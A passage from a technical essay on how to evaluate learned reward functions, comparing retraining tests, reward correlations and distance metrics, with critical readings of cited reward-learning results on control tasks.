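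Their explanation is that a well-practised sampler produces mostly good clips, so the comparisons contain little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good, which a new policy needs first. They found no significant effect in small grid environments, so the effect may depend on the task.

One of those grids had an inside room and an outside room, and the program earned its reward by staying inside. When McKinney and colleagues used a single neural network for the reward, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When they averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five, so scoring them alone would not have revealed the difference.

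The samplers had rarely gone outside, so the data hardly constrained the reward there, and a single network sometimes gave an outside square a higher reward than any inside one. Averaging the rewards from several networks makes such errors rarer. Suppose there are 50 poorly explored squares, each network's errors there are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an error above 2 creates a false goal. The chance of at least one false goal is 68% with one network and about 0.02% with the average of five. Real networks trained on similar data make similar mistakes, so the benefit will usually be smaller.

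McKinney and colleagues accept that none of this matters to someone who needs a policy only for the training environment, since that person can keep the sampler and discard the reward. But they argue that a method has learned only a policy if its rewards cannot train new policies.

Later results were more encouraging. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used simulated preferences to learn a correction to add to each flawed hand-written reward. They then trained policies from scratch on the repaired rewards for traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing, using three random seeds. The policies were nearly optimal in all three tasks.

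The way they collected preferences may have helped. In each round they compared trajectories from a policy trained on the current reward with trajectories from a fixed reference policy. The trained policy's trajectories show which mistakes in the reward training exploits, and the reference policy's trajectories keep other kinds of behaviour in the data. A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as a competent one, which suggests that the reference policy helped mainly by adding variety.

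When trained for more steps than the repair used, the retrained traffic policy did no worse and the pandemic policy improved, but the insulin policy eventually deteriorated. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for as many steps as the repair used. This is sensible advice, but it means the insulin reward works only if training stops before the policy starts to exploit the reward's remaining errors. A retraining test should therefore continue well past the point where the policy first looks good.

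### Correlations next to returns

Xue and colleagues report correlations and policy returns for REPRESENT, MSRD and SSRR (the method for imperfect demonstrations that does not split the reward). They trained the REPRESENT and SSRR policies with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each cell below gives a policy's true return and, in brackets, the correlation of the reward it came from.

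| Task and strategy | Demonstrations | REPRESENT | SSRR on one strategy | MSRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 1 | 1,198 | 1,316 (0.938) | 1,188 (0.933) | 1,149 (0.653) |
| Hopper, 2 | 1,588 | 2,893 (0.957) | 1,563 (0.916) | 1,443 (0.704) |
| Half-cheetah, 1 | 1,243 | 3,930 (0.930) | -256 (0.913) | 1,201 (0.627) |
| Half-cheetah, 2 | 1,173 | 3,861 (0.928) | 2,014 (0.912) | 1,410 (0.656) |
| Double pendulum, 1 | 862 | 9,351 (0.999) | 9,290 (0.434) | 30 (-0.361) |
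| Double pendulum, 2 | 1,218 | 9,350 (0.999) | 9,315 (0.946) | 30 (-0.269) |

REPRESENT has the highest correlation and return in every row, but correlation predicts return poorly. SSRR's two half-cheetah rewards had almost the same correlation, yet one produced a return of 2,014 and the other -256, far below the demonstrations. MSRD's reward for the same strategy had a correlation of 0.627 and produced a return of 1,201. D-REX, which also doesn't split the reward, learns it by ranking imitations of the demonstrations with different amounts of noise. Its correlations were 0.649 on the hopper and 0.779 on the half-cheetah, but its returns were 0.91 and 3,149.

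SSRR's failure on the half-cheetah may come from the policies Xue and colleagues used to generate their test trajectories. None of those policies was trained on SSRR's reward, so their training didn't steer them toward states where that reward was too high.

For example, suppose five test trajectories have true returns of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a recovered reward gives exactly the same returns, so the correlation is 1. Another behaviour, absent from the test, has a true return of -1 and a recovered return of 10. A good training algorithm will find it and produce a policy with a lower true return than all five test trajectories. Adding this behaviour to the test would lower the correlation to -0.30.

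Alternatively, Soft Actor-Critic may have failed on a reasonable reward. Xue and colleagues do not report the failed policy's return under SSRR's own reward, which would help decide between the two explanations. They also give no spread for the true returns, so the average of -256 over five trials could come from five poor policies or from a mixture of good and terrible ones. A small error in the recovered reward can also switch the policy from good behaviour to bad while barely changing the correlation. For example, an error of 0.2 can do this if good behaviour has a recovered return of 10 and bad behaviour 9.9.

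On the double pendulum, SSRR's first reward showed the opposite pattern: its average correlation was low, but the policy trained on it was almost perfect. The correlation had a standard deviation of 0.825 over five seeds. Since no correlation can exceed 1, at least one seed must have had a correlation below -0.7. Yet none of the five policies can have failed, because their average return of 9,290 was close to the best in the table. Either a reward that ranked the test trajectories largely backwards trained a good policy, or the five trials did not use the five rewards behind the correlation, and Xue and colleagues do not say which.

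Training on a recovered reward can produce a good policy even when recovered and true returns are uncorrelated, because training depends mainly on which behaviour has the highest recovered return. Suppose five policies have true returns of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and recovered returns of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 6. The correlation is 0 because the recovered returns put the four worst policies in reverse order, but the best policy still has the highest recovered return. An algorithm that explores widely enough will find it, although one that improves a policy in small steps may get stuck at the worst policy.

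Xue and colleagues describe their returns as the highest true reward that the final policy achieved, averaged over five trials, but the caption of their table calls them average cumulative rewards. If they picked the best moment in each trial, they used the true reward to decide when to stop, which someone with only the recovered reward could not do. Picking the best moment would also hide temporary collapses in performance, such as those of both REPRESENT and SSRR at around 19,000 and 26,000 training iterations on the second double-pendulum strategy. SSRR's typical result would then be even lower than the reported -256.

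The returns give no sign that REPRESENT's task network isolates the shared goal better than its combined rewards do. A policy trained only on the task reward should earn the most true task reward, because it has no style to maintain, but on the half-cheetah it earned 3,540, less than either of the combined-reward policies. Adding a third strategy should have made the shared goal easier to identify, but when Xue and colleagues added one, the task policy's return fell to 2,901 and those of the first two strategies fell to 2,279 and 3,221. These differences may be noise. Xue and colleagues did not train a policy on MSRD's task reward, so the returns cannot be used to compare the two methods' task rewards.

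### From the best action to the whole reward

Policy training and correlation set different standards for what counts as a correct reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* arranges several such standards from weak to strong:

- The *best-response distance* is the true reward lost by taking the action that the recovered reward ranks first.
- The *policy divergence* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the maximum-entropy policies for the two rewards, so it also depends on how often each policy takes the other actions.
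- *Norm-based distances* compare the reward values themselves, for instance by taking the largest difference for any action.

Suppose the true rewards for actions A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the temperature is 1. Four recovered rewards then compare as follows.

| Recovered rewards | Best-response distance | Policy divergence | Largest difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.5 |
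| 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 18 | 1 |

The first two rewards each swap one pair of actions. Only the second swap changes the best action, but neither the correlation nor the largest difference distinguishes between the two rewards. The third reward is a harmless shift and the fourth is a change of scale, but the norm-based distance counts both as errors. A stronger standard is therefore useful only when the shift and scale are known.

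Training a policy estimates the best-response distance, with some added error from the training algorithm. The stronger standards may be impossible to meet, depending on the demonstrator. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a learner whose average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can match this learner's best action by predicting whichever action the learner took last. But the paper proves that no method can guarantee a small average error on the other two standards, because a learner who settles on A may reveal nothing about B and C.

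If the learner instead settles into maximum-entropy behaviour with a known temperature, an observer who knows the sum of the rewards can recover all of them from how often the learner takes each action. If every recovered reward is within δ of the true one, the action with the highest recovered reward has a true reward at most 2δ below that of the best action.

### Reporting the tests together

Correlation and reward distances measure whether two rewards agree over a chosen range of behaviour, including mediocre behaviour that a trained policy would abandon. Policy training tests whether the reward leads a particular algorithm to good behaviour in a particular environment, and a transfer test checks this after the old solution stops working. Gleave and colleagues recommend reporting EPIC distance alongside policy results, and the half-cheetah and double-pendulum results support reporting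 both correlations and returns.

If the correlation is high but the trained policy performs poorly, a researcher can add the policy's trajectories to the correlation test. If the recovered reward gives them high returns, it has an error that the original test set missed. If the correlation is low but the policy performs well, the researcher can train again in altered environments to check whether the reward's errors in ranking lower-return trajectories matter.

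The comparison that would suit the table-tennis study, between policies trained on the task reward and policies trained on the combined reward, can also test a split reward in simulation. There, the researcher can score each policy with both the true task reward and the true strategy reward. The researcher should train every policy from scratch, with several seeds. If the split is right and training succeeds, the task policy should earn at least as much task reward as any other, and each combined policy should earn more of its own strategy reward than the task policy does, unless the task already leads to that style. The results should include the average and spread of the scores at the end of training, because without the true reward nobody could have told when during training a policy was at its best.
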